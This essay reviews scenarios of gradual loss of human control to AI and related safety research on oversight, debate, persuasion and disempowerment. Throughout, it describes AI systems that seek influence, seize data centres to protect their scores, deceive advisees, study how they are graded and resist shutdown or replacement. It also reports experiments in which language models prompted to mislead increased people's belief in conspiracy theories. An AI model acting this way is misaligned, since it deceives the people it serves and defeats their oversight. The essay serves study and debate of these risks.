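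The Future of Life Foundation ran a competition for such tools in 2026 and announced more than $200,000 in awards on 1 October. Entrants had to help people investigate three questions: where COVID-19 came from, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are healthy. The COVID-19 question shows how difficult this work is. In early 2024 two men debated it for 15 hours with $100,000 at stake, and both judges decided that the virus had passed naturally from animals to people. Yet the foundation notes that six probability calculations based on the same evidence differed by 23 orders of magnitude.

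Careful, explicit reasoning from shared evidence therefore didn't lead people to agree. A map of the argument might have helped by showing which assumptions caused the disagreement. For instance, two analysts might agree on every fact about the first cases but have very different views of how likely those cases would be to cluster around a market if the virus had escaped from a laboratory. Readers would still have to decide which analyst was right, but they would know which assumption to investigate.

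### The same skill spreads falsehoods

The trial by Costello and colleagues showed that AI can move people towards the truth when its operators instruct it to. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested the opposite instruction. Leading models prompted to mislead people increased their belief in conspiracy theories, and on average arguing against a theory was no more effective than arguing for it. Participants also rated the misleading AI more favourably on several measures.

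The truth still had some advantages. When the researchers immediately corrected the AI's false claims, participants typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Very large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against a theory than for one. Arguing against a theory also made people less willing to share it, on average, even where their belief didn't fall. If truthful and misleading bots compete for the same audience, the truthful ones may therefore have more influence.

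That hopeful conclusion requires corrections to reach the people who were misled. The researchers in the experiment knew which claims were false and gave every misled participant the correction, but nobody in Christiano's 2021 story knows which reports are false, so nobody can correct them.

Other experiments suggest that optimizing for persuasion damages accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 per cent. Adapting arguments to the individual mattered less. The most persuasive models succeeded largely by supplying a lot of information, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

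This is close to the divergence Christiano predicted. Facts persuade people, so at first a more persuasive system may also be more informative. When it is pushed to be more persuasive still, it produces more statements that sound like facts, and a listener can't check dozens of them during a conversation. AI has also kept getting more persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI had beaten champion debaters at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

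The number of minds a tool changes is therefore a poor test of whether it helps people understand. Finnveden suggests asking people questions about a subject after they have discussed related topics with an AI. If they answer worse than people who never spoke to it, the AI may be misleading them, even if each of its statements is true. He also wants developers to compare how well a system can convince people of true things with how well it can convince them of anything. If it were much better at convincing them of true things, that would mean its arguments depend on being right.

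### Trusting a helper that nobody can check

All these tests need questions with known answers. But people will most want help with questions they can't answer or check themselves, so they need some other reason to trust an AI tool. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that this problem will grow as AI takes over building these tools. Anyone with enough computing power will then be able to produce an impressive one, and the hard part will be getting people to trust the right ones.

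Outside evaluators could give people one reason to trust an AI system by testing it for bias. They can give it the same dispute twice, with the parties' names swapped, and see whether its judgment changes. If it takes a safety complaint less seriously when the complaint concerns its own developer, it is biased. Evaluators can detect this without knowing whether the complaint is justified. They can also vary the user's apparent opinion to detect flattery, or check whether the system tells conservatives and socialists contradictory things.

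Such tests reveal only inconsistency, so a system that misjudges every safety complaint in the same direction would pass. A capable system might also behave differently when it recognizes a test, and OpenAI's agents have already put great effort into studying how a program was grading them. Forethought suggests varying the methods to make it harder for developers to train for the test.

People could also ask several assistants from rival developers the same question. Finnveden imagines organizations with different politics each training their own truth-seeking AI and seeing whether the answers converge. If three assistants each get 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their mistakes are independent, an answer they all give is wrong only about once in 730 times. If half of each assistant's mistakes instead come from falsehoods that all three learned from the same training data, a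 unanimous answer is wrong about once in 17 times. A user who sees only the three matching answers can't tell whether the mistakes are independent or shared.

Rivalry between assistants helps more if each has to point out flaws in the others' arguments, because a person may be able to check a specific flaw even if they can't solve the whole problem. A patient who couldn't diagnose an illness could still look up whether a cited study exists. This works only while people can understand the decisive flaw, and by the end of Christiano's 2021 story they no longer can.

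A long record of correct answers would be more convincing. If evaluators check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate on such questions is below 1 per cent. The calculation doesn't apply to questions of a different kind. A system that lied only when nobody could check its answers would have a perfect record. So would an honest system that had learned good methods for short forecasts but bad ones for long forecasts, if evaluators had checked only the short ones.

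Finnveden proposes testing whether people can detect a deceptive AI adviser. One team would make the adviser as subtly misleading as possible about events a few months away, and researchers would see whether the people it advised noticed. If they accepted terrible forecasts, developers should assume that a scheming AI could fool people about the more distant future too. If they usually caught the deception, their methods would deserve more trust. This gives the best evidence of any of these proposals because it tests people's ability to resist deception in cases where the truth eventually comes out. It still can't rule out a future system that deceives better than the test team's did.

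When people can't judge an answer at all, developers may use AI to judge other AI, and Forethought asks whether errors would then shrink or multiply. A simple model shows what this depends on. Let E be the share of a system's judgements that are wrong. Each new generation inherits some errors from the system that trained it and adds a few of its own:

E(next) = rE + e.

Suppose a process starts with no errors and each generation adds new errors at a rate e of 1 per cent. If each generation also passes on half the errors it inherits, so that r is 0.5, the error rate never rises above 2 per cent. If inherited errors lead to further errors, so that r is 1.1, the error rate reaches about 16 per cent after ten generations and keeps rising. Nobody knows the value of r for hard philosophical or political questions, and measuring it requires independent answers, which people lack.

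Forethought also worries that a mediocre tool could become popular early, then keep people's trust by recommending itself and disparaging its rivals until better tools had no chance. To prevent this, Forethought wants tools whose workings outsiders can audit, so that people can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. The organizations with the most computing power may also have commercial or political reasons to shape the tools' answers. Forethought suggests that smaller groups with better incentives publish evaluations of the tools, which cost less than building them.

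None of this fully replaces alignment. Finnveden notes that an AI trained to predict share prices might develop deep theories about the economy, while its developers saw only the prices. Getting at that hidden knowledge is a hard alignment problem. If developers can aim AI only at what they can measure, as Part I assumes, the AI meant to tell people about the drift will drift too. The tools would help most in the middle of the story, when AI systems know more than people about many subjects but people can still check a useful share of the systems' claims.

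### Dependence, uniform views and unwelcome truths

Even a trustworthy AI helper could leave people worse at thinking. Forethought worries that people's skills will fade with disuse, and Sahoo has the same worry about institutions. Finnveden adds that fewer people would bother to develop good judgement if they no longer needed it to succeed. A manager with bad judgement now tends to lose money or the job, but that would change if AI made all the decisions that affected the manager's success.

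The design of a tool affects how serious this is. A browser that shows the missing context and the original source lets readers evaluate an article themselves, and may even teach them what to look for, whereas a "false" label only gives them a verdict to accept. But the label is quicker, so busy people may prefer it.

If most people relied on the same few systems, they might also come to share the same mistakes. Evans and colleagues warn that a government could capture the body that judges truthfulness and use it for propaganda, or that the body could entrench today's errors in good faith. An official standard in 1900 would probably have penalized an AI for saying that continents move. To reduce these risks, Evans and colleagues would punish only clear falsehoods, encourage AI to propose unconventional theories as long as it presented them truthfully, and give little weight to past rulings.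 They would also not apply the rules to human speech. These precautions would limit a captured body only if someone could enforce them against it.

Weak demand may be a more immediate obstacle. Forethought concedes that most people won't seek out tools that check what they read, so it suggests building them into browsers and social networks, or giving them to experts whose work benefits everyone else. Nearly everyone uses weather forecasts, for example, that are based on satellite data hardly anyone looks at.

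That approach could work even if few readers change their minds, because it would affect what public figures dare to say. Suppose a politician gains 10 from a lie and loses 50 if someone exposes it. The politician can expect to benefit from lying as long as the chance of exposure is below 20 per cent. If cheap AI checking raises that chance from 10 to 30 per cent, the politician does better by being honest. But if voters hardly care about lies, and the politician loses only 5 when exposed, lying is worthwhile even when exposure is certain. Forethought describes these as two stable states, one in which people expect honesty and punish lies, and one in which lies are so normal that nobody bothers to punish them. Better tools could help a society stay in the first state, but might not be enough to get it out of the second.

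Some people will also resist particular truths. Companies and politicians that a tool rated unreliable would attack it, and might build rival tools that rated them highly. Ordinary users have reasons to prefer comfortable answers too. Participants in the 2026 conspiracy experiment preferred the AI that argued for falsehoods, just as some Claude users approved of conversations that misled them.

Finnveden sees an opportunity to get agreement on methods before their results are known. People usually believe that good methods will prove them right, so they may support a method at first and oppose it once they see the results. Rival parties could agree today on how an independent AI forecaster would judge the effects of automation on jobs, while each expects it to confirm its own view. If the forecaster's answer then went against one party, that party would have a reason to call it biased, but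 would also have to explain why it had accepted the method.

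## What the stories share, where they differ and how much they need slow progress

In all six accounts, people hand work to AI because it is useful, and nobody decides to give up control of society. People come to depend on systems they no longer understand, and when they try to take the work back, they would have to give up too much or something stops them. The accounts disagree about what causes the damage and what is left afterwards.

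| Account | What goes wrong first | Must AI seek power? | Must AI be misaligned? | Who ends up in control | Sudden end? | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano 2019, Part I | Institutions pursue measures that drift away from what people want | Not at first, but probably for the loss to last | Yes | AI systems with measurable goals | No | Ways to train AI on goals that are hard to measure |
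| Christiano 2019, Part II | Training produces systems that seek influence | Yes | Yes | Influence-seeking AI systems | Usually | Catching such systems, or staying able to recover if they fail |
| Christiano 2021 | AI systems learn to make results look good | Only to protect their scores | Yes | AI systems that control their own scores | Yes | Checks that people can still follow, or a joint slowdown |
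| Critch | Competition pushes people out of companies | No, though the companies defend themselves | Disputed, but the companies in his story are | Automated companies | No | Rules that bind every competitor, or AI that protects people |
| Kasirzadeh | Many smaller harms weaken society | No | No | Nobody | Yes | Repairing the damage before a large shock |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people | No | Disputed | Institutions run by AI, or a few people in Davidson's version | No | Keeping enough human influence to reverse course |

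### Whether AI seeks power

Power-seeking matters because it determines how late people can still act. Suppose a city wants to replace its AI-run police with human officers. If the AI is only following a bad target, the city has to recruit and train people, and may have a few years of poor policing. But an AI that works to keep its position can produce figures that make the change look dangerous, and the city may never try.

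The systems don't have to seek power from the start. The systems in Christiano's 2021 story seize data centres because their scores depend on it, and Critch's companies fortify their factories so that production can continue. Some kind of resistance appears late in both stories and in both parts of Christiano's 2019 essay.

Kasirzadeh therefore needs another reason why people could not recover, as do Kulveit and colleagues. Kasirzadeh relies on a collapse too deep to rebuild from, and Kulveit and colleagues rely on institutions that no longer respond to people. Neither reason has strong evidence behind it. However, proof that AI systems almost never seek power would refute Part II of "What failure looks like" but neither of these accounts.

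### Whether everyone loses control

Shulman and Davidson both argue that leaders with honest AI advisers would stop in time. Their arguments rely on the most powerful people being in danger too, as they would be if everyone lost control. If only most people lose control, the people best placed to stop the process gain from it. Honest advisers would then tell rulers that they are safe, so the advice would give them no reason to stop.

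Intent alignment also has opposite effects in the two cases. It prevents the outcome in which nobody is in charge, because an army of machines that reliably obeys the president can't turn on the president. But that army would also obey an order to fire on a crowd, which human soldiers might refuse.

### How researchers rated the early stories

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports how likely people working on AI safety or governance thought the two parts of *What failure looks like* were. The survey went out to 135 of them in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate the probability of five scenarios and of "other scenarios". The five were a sudden takeover by one system, Part I and Part II of *What failure looks like*, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse.

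The median estimates were almost equal for the five scenarios, at 10 to 12.5 per cent each, and 20 per cent for the rest. Individual respondents disagreed a lot. About two-thirds of them gave at least three scenarios 10 per cent or less, but every scenario got 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent. The six medians add up to at most 82.5 per cent because a median doesn't reflect how high the highest answers are. The averages do, and they were 15 to 18 per cent for each of the five scenarios and 25 per cent for the rest.

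On average, answers differed from the mean by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. The figure would have been about 28 points if the respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different answer. Most respondents had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die).

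About 69 per cent of respondents said they now thought a sudden takeover less likely than they had in their first year in the field, though some may have changed their view only because they now expected another catastrophe to happen first. The median respondent still gave a total probability of 50 per cent to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control.

The survey can't show how likely a catastrophe is, since respondents had to assume one. Its definitions also make the two parts of Christiano's essay harder to compare. Part I excluded any case in which Part II or a sudden takeover also happened, so someone who expected a long drift followed by a takeover had to count that under Part II. One respondent recalled being unsure whether to include a nuclear war that aligned AI could have prevented. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett advise readers to treat the findings cautiously.

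The survey also came before the other four accounts in the table. The most popular answer was "other scenarios", and most of the scenarios respondents described had never been made public. In 2020, then, researchers gave considerable weight to stories that had not yet been open to public criticism.

### The same failures at higher speed

*What failure looks like* describes a world in which many people use AI. Christiano thought that faster progress made such a world less likely. If takeoff were fast enough, he expected events to look more like the older picture of a sudden takeover, but with the same basic problems occurring inside an AI laboratory.

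Parts of Christiano's account could easily happen inside an AI laboratory. A company that uses AI to do its research also relies on measures such as benchmark results, and a system that seeks influence could try to take control of the company's computers before it had any role in the wider economy. Other parts need slower progress, because otherwise voters, courts and rival companies would have no time to react, and society would not have spent years becoming dependent on AI. Christiano thought fast progress made the problems worse, but even a version that took several years frightened him.

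Critch argues that competition can push people aside at any speed, because the process depends on how the competitors affect one another. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he adds two kinds of fast story. One is a "flash war", in which two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons and each threatens to destroy the other if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening. In one version the machines retaliate automatically, and in another they mislead the people responsible for ordering retaliation. Everyone dies in both versions. More reliable detectors would lower the risk, but the danger also comes from the policy of answering threats with threats.

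The other is a "flash economy", a Production Web that forms within about a year. A company that wants to promote its digital currency releases free software for automated bargaining, and developers use it to build organizations that run themselves. Dozens exist by day 60. Some set up anonymous news sites and leak true information that makes companies more willing to deal with them. By day 150 the organizations have agreements with almost every major company. They build free houses, at first 10,000 a day, and give some homeowners cars and yachts so that they won't call for regulation.

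In the second year the organizations broker a deal to abolish nuclear weapons, after armed drones are sent to some of the leaders who have to agree. Three of the organizations then cover the Earth with factories that each build five more factories a day. At that rate, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days if none ran out of materials. People then die out as they do in the slower versions.

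The flash economy shows that many systems can take part even in a very fast failure, but only because the company gave its software away. If the company had kept the software, only it would have had such systems, and the story would have been close to Bostrom's. The drones that visit reluctant leaders also make this version look much more like a seizure of power than the slow versions.

### Does slower progress make people safer?

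One commenter on Critch's post argued that slower progress reduces the risk from many systems, but reduces the risk from a single system much more. The commenter reasoned that a single system can surprise people only if it improves quickly, whereas people can see the danger and coordinate when many systems spread slowly. A disaster involving many systems would therefore require people to keep failing to coordinate for years. The commenter knew of no exact precedent for such a long failure, but thought the response to COVID-19 and the years before the Second World War came close.

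Suppose, using invented numbers, that fast progress carries a 20 per cent risk of takeover by one system and a 10 per cent risk of a failure among many systems. Slow progress might cut these to 2 and 6 per cent. The total would fall from 30 to 8 per cent, but the share from failures among many systems would rise from a third to three-quarters. Someone who expected slow progress could then be less worried overall and still think Critch's kind of story is the main danger.

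Extra time also helps only if repairs work. If people can fix every fault as systems improve, they end up with AI they can rely on. If they can't fix even the early faults, repeated accidents will give them a strong reason to stop. The most dangerous case lies between the two, where repairs work well enough for people to hand over more power and then fail on more capable systems. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes this case, which slow progress alone doesn't rule out.

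### Could one company or country still pull ahead?

Gradual progress might not keep power divided either. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's view that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, but still saw at least a 30 per cent chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

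His argument began with military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He believed that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. If progress is 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be enough to do the same, and if it is 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be enough.

Kokotajlo thought one AI company could keep such a lead because a company can guard its secrets better than a country can. England tried to stop its early industrial technology from spreading and failed. By contrast, the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He didn't expect spying to speed up as much as research. He also noted that investors were already willing to fund AI companies for years without a profit, so a company could afford to keep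 its discoveries to itself.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later withdrew the central argument, explaining that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a company has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 ideas a year, the company is three years ahead. If the rival instead gains 100 ideas a year, mostly from public research, the same 30 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months. Faster progress cuts the lead needed to take over the world from 30 years to three, but it cuts the company's actual lead by the same factor, so the company still has only a tenth of the lead it needs.

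The company can escape this only by producing much of the progress itself. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing about 30 per cent of all strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably pull far enough ahead. It might gain control of a government through lobbying and political campaigns rather than war, and he usually imagined that AI systems would already have taken over the company. He had also come to consider a version of Part II the most plausible catastrophe, which brought his view closer to Christiano's.

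### The pace in 2026

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines the results of many AI benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Progress on this index sped up in 2024 and has been roughly steady since.

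AI's share of the research has changed much faster. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so the figure is rough. It also covers only one company, so it can't be compared with Kokotajlo's 30 per cent, which refers to all relevant research.

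The index can hold steady while AI's share of the work grows rapidly. Suppose people's time is the only limit on research and AI does 26 per cent of the work instantly. People still have to do the other 74 per cent, so research goes only about 35 per cent faster. If AI did 90 per cent, research would go ten times faster. The early effects are therefore easy to miss. A shortage of computing power for experiments could keep even the later effects small. Cunningham and co-authors found that the feedback loops in which AI speeds up AI research are not yet self-sustaining.

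Progress can also be smooth and still leave little time. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes one such case, an older model by Tom Davidson. In the model, AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

Faster AI research would most threaten the premise that people will already be widely using systems almost as capable as the best ones. Suppose a company needs six months to test and release a model. With the index rising by 15 points a year, its best unreleased system would be 7.5 points ahead of the one its customers use. If research became four times as fast and testing and release still took six months, the gap would be 30 points, more than the 24 points between GPT-4, released in 2023, and GPT-5. The public would be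 learning from the mistakes of much weaker systems, and competitors who had only those systems could not keep the leader in check.

Fast progress would weaken Part II of "What failure looks like" the least, since systems can seek influence inside a laboratory. Critch's story would still work if rivals obtained the same technology quickly. Kasirzadeh's would lose the decades in which harms build up, though a society weakened by some of them would be less prepared for a sudden takeover. "Gradual Disempowerment" depends the most on slow progress. Students give up on careers, officials retire and cultures change over many years, and a takeover in the third year would come before most of that had happened.

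## How the stories changed which safety work seemed urgent

A researcher who expects a sudden takeover has to finish the most important work before the first very powerful system exists, because nobody will get to learn from a failed attempt. This made theory urgent, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years on mathematical questions about how an ideal agent should reason, make decisions and accept correction. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. That promise makes most sense if a single project will decide the outcome, as in the sudden-takeover scenario.

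The gradual stories weaken the case for both priorities. Researchers can experiment on weaker systems if those fail first, and the most careful laboratory can't protect people from the rest if hundreds of companies and governments use AI. Each story supports a different kind of work, although in several cases the work came before the story.

### Overseeing work that people cannot check

In Part I of *What failure looks like* and in Christiano's 2021 story, people lose control because they can't judge what AI systems do for them. The natural remedy is scalable oversight, which means ways for people to judge work that is too complicated for them to check alone. The two best-known proposals, amplification and debate, come from 2018 papers that Christiano co-wrote. *What failure looks like* appeared a year later and explained why this research, already under way, mattered.

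In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to AI assistants and combines their answers. Developers then train a new AI to produce the combined answer directly, and it becomes the assistant for harder questions. An auditor who can't judge a factory's accounts might split them into ten parts, then repeat the split twice, so that assistants check 1,000 items small enough for a person to understand. This works only if the question can be split this way and each generation of assistants can keep the next one honest. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied how well weaker language models oversee stronger ones in four games. At a gap of 400 Elo points, where a stronger chess player expects to win about 10 of every 11 points, it estimated that the overseer would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in a game based on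 debate and 9 to 14 per cent of the time in the other three.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a person decides who won, and developers reward the winner. Developers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. If one system says the factory's accounts are honest, its opponent can pick the worst tenth of them, then the worst tenth of that, then the worst item in what remains. After these three choices, the judge has to check only one item out of 1,000. But a dishonest system might split a false claim into 1,000 plausible pieces, so that its opponent knows the claim is wrong but can't find the faulty piece. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed that one AI split up the claim and the other estimate how likely each piece is to be true. They proved that an honest debater could then win with about as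 much computation as its opponent, as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. The proof doesn't show that real arguments meet this condition, or that human judges would decide well.

Eight months after the 2021 story, the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's new organization, published a closely related report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu). In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras, and a thief could take the diamond but leave every camera showing it in place. The problem is how developers could train the AI to say what it knows about the diamond when people can score it only by what the cameras show. The 2021 story ends with a larger version of this problem, in which the sensors show good news whatever happens.

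### Competition and institutions

Critch's story also came after the research it supports. In November 2020 he published a ranking of research areas by how much they would help humanity survive AI. He put accountability, interpretability and computational social choice (the mathematics of group decisions) near the top, and preference learning, which teaches AI what a user wants, near the bottom, partly because he expected companies to fund it anyway. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* explains that the earlier post stressed settings with many people and AI systems but gave no concrete account of how humanity might die out, and it offers the Production Web as one.

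In his ranking, Critch gave a low score to multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains groups of AI systems to act together or against one another. Better training of that kind could easily produce the fast automated bargaining that drives his story. He describes the real task as mechanism design, which means choosing rules under which self-interested participants produce a good result. The fine in the two-firm race is a simple example. A harder example would be finding out what companies would need to see before they trusted a more cooperative arrangement.

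Critch later changed his own work to fit his forecast. In a 2024 post explaining the change, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually give up control after the arrival of artificial general intelligence and die out as a result. He expected most of that risk to fall between 2030 and 2040. He moved into AI for health care because he thought industries that look after people would keep human survival economically valuable.

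Allan Dafoe, who had written about structural risk with Zwetsloot, made a similar argument for governance in *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020). He thought that people who came to the subject through superintelligence paid too little attention to other ways AI could do lasting harm, such as upsetting nuclear deterrence, strengthening dictators, or creating competition so intense that societies give up things they value to keep up. Because nobody could say in advance which of these problems would matter most, Dafoe wanted to build a broad field of experts who could advise governments and companies when important decisions arose, instead of relying on a few finished policies.

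### Four kinds of intervention

*Gradual Disempowerment* comes closest to setting out a separate agenda, proposing four kinds of work. Kulveit and colleagues admit, however, that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process they describe.

| Intervention | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring human influence | Tracking who really makes decisions in companies, culture and government | Nobody knows which level of influence is too low |
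| Limiting AI's influence | Mandatory human oversight, limits on AI owning property, taxes on AI revenue | Companies and countries gain by avoiding the limits |
| Strengthening human influence | Faster democratic processes, laws people can understand, AI delegates that argue for each person | More control over one institution can expose it to trouble from another |
| Aligning whole systems | Research on how people and AI can share institutions that still serve people | Nobody has described the goal clearly |

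Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more people gain by breaking it. Suppose a law requires a firm to keep people in charge of its purchasing, at a cost of $2 million a year. The fine for breaking the law is $10 million, and inspectors catch one offender in four. The expected fine is $2.5 million, so the firm obeys. If better AI raises the cost of obeying to $5 million, the same fine no longer deters the firm. Regulators would have to keep raising penalties as AI improved, and countries without the law would grow faster.

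Giving people more control isn't always an improvement either. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would serve citizens better in the long run, because a state that followed every change in public opinion would be more exposed to a culture shaped by machines. They hope AI delegates could help people keep up. A delegate might read every planning application in a town and object on a resident's behalf, which few residents have time to do.

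The last kind of work, which they call "ecosystem alignment", has no agreed aim. Duvenaud wrote in a forum discussion that he had spent two years asking people at the major AI companies what a good future after human-level AI would look like, and that almost none had thought about it in detail. The closest thing he found to a plan was a checklist by Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, but Duvenaud said it barely addressed power, the state or the role of people.

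One way to make progress is to study a single institution. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the research questions of Kulveit and colleagues to armed forces. Its questions are how to tell AI that helps officers from AI that displaces them, where the tipping points lie, and which remedies work. It recommends finding the kinds of judgement at which people are still better than AI, and following armies over time to detect a loss of human influence early. It concedes that even in this single institution, officers might give up their authority before anyone notices, and that researchers still need a formal definition of what they are trying to detect.

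### A tax on AI use

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a token tax, which is a surcharge on each use of a model, collected at the point of sale. It is one of the most specific proposals for limiting AI's influence. They name gradual disempowerment as one of four dangers the tax should reduce, along with government fiscal crises, lower living standards and global inequality. If a customer in Greece spends $1,000 with an American AI company and the rate is 10 per cent, Greece receives $100. The tax depends on where the customer is, so the company can't avoid it by moving its data centre to a country with lower taxes.

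A company could still cheat by reporting fewer tokens than it processed. The proposal has the cloud provider that runs the model check the count in up to three stages:

1. The provider compares the company's report with its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, it charges a standard rate, worked out from the average use of that type of model.
3. If that fails too, the company has to open the model's workings to an outside auditor.

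Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the technical problems in the first two stages are unsolved, so for now only the most intrusive stage would work. A firm that ran a freely available model on its own machines would escape the cloud provider's checks. They suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such firms.

Irwin and colleagues also consider a tax on computation, which would be easier to audit than a token tax. They object that a company could halve its bill by making a model twice as efficient, even though the model replaced just as much human work. Under a token tax, the bill would stay the same. AI companies might respond to either tax by moving abroad, and the United States might retaliate, as it threatened to when European countries taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues answer that governments could start by taxing only companies with high revenue, and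 that a group of countries would be harder to intimidate than one.

The proposal only partly fits its purpose. To avoid discouraging investment, the tax would apply only to final customers and exempt sales between businesses. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would therefore pay nothing, even though this kind of replacement makes states and firms stop needing people. The revenue could also be small. The worker in the earlier example pays $15,000 a year in tax. If AI did the same job for $5,000 worth of tokens, a 10 per cent tax would raise $500 even without the exemption, and replacing all the lost revenue would take a rate of 300 per cent. Taxes on the employer's higher profits might make up some of the shortfall. If the token tax did raise a lot, the state would depend on AI for revenue instead of on its citizens' work, which is the condition Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

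### Whether people and money moved

The clearest effects of *Gradual Disempowerment* are on other research. Sharma and colleagues, who include two of its authors, relate their study of Claude conversations directly to it. The papers on token taxes and military AI cite it as a reason for their proposals. In the summer of 2025, four of its authors supervised a project at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, on how disempowerment could become permanent (GideonF, 2025, *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*).

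Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit also organized a workshop on the subject on 14 July 2025, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning (Schaeffer 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*). The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute supported it (*David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*). One speaker, Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether goodness can compete. He distinguished the competitive disadvantage of making AI safe from that of having values at all, which can mean refusing to do certain things even when they would be useful.

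A second event followed in San Diego in December. The draft programme in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* lists Korinek, Kasirzadeh and Beren Millidge, along with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* announced another for May 2026 in Berkeley, with political economy as one of its themes. These meetings show that the organisers could attract people from economics and from leading laboratories, but not that the laboratories assigned anyone to the problem.

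80,000 Hours published a separate problem profile on the subject, taking its six main claims from the paper. The organization labels the profile "exploratory", says it is very unsure how likely the scenarios are, and guesses that more research would help most. It recommends people with backgrounds in history, economics, sociology and political science as well as machine learning. The profile refers readers to the organization's general board of AI safety and policy jobs for vacancies, so it is evidence of new career advice but not of new jobs. It also lists four organizations where such research might be possible. One of them, Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, as the profile discloses.

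Some later activity has no clear link to the stories. The International Conference on Learning Representations hosted a *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop* (2026) in April, but it had different organizers, and a similar title is weak evidence of influence. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on 2 July 2026, offered substantial funding for a related problem, with typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months. But Longview defines the danger as a small group gaining lasting control over everyone else, which also describes the coups Davidson worries about. A funder could have reached that concern without reading any of the gradual stories.

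Duvenaud doesn't argue for moving a lot of funding to gradual disempowerment. When asked how to divide resources, he said that the danger of AI turning on people was still underfunded, and that gradual disempowerment was "much less shovel-ready", meaning that it has fewer projects people could start right away. He added that the two problems might need different skills, in which case they would compete less for the same researchers.

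### Can the gradual problems wait?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that most of this work should wait until researchers have dealt with sudden dangers such as an AI takeover or a coup. Signs of those may appear too late for anyone to respond, and whoever is behind them will fight back. Gradual disempowerment would develop slowly enough for people to learn what was going wrong, and they would have powerful AI to help them. If it threatened everyone, everyone would also have an enormous incentive to stop it.

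The usual reply is that people may understand the problem better later but have less power to do anything about it. Suppose that each year better knowledge makes an hour of work 20 per cent more effective, but people lose 10 per cent of their leverage over companies and governments. An hour of work then achieves 8 per cent more for each year they wait, and about twice as much after ten years. If they instead lose 25 per cent of their leverage each year, an hour achieves 10 per cent less for each year they wait, and about a third as much after ten years. Nobody has measured either rate, so the general argument doesn't establish whether waiting is better.

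GideonF looks for ways people could lose their leverage even if researchers knew how to build powerful AI that always shuts down when asked. As in the earlier stories, people may depend on AI too heavily to switch it off, and organizations that use the off switch may lose business to those that never do. People might also give up the switch willingly, because they had come to see shutdown as killing or because the law gave AI a right to keep running. GideonF gives no probabilities for these sketches and published them to invite criticism.

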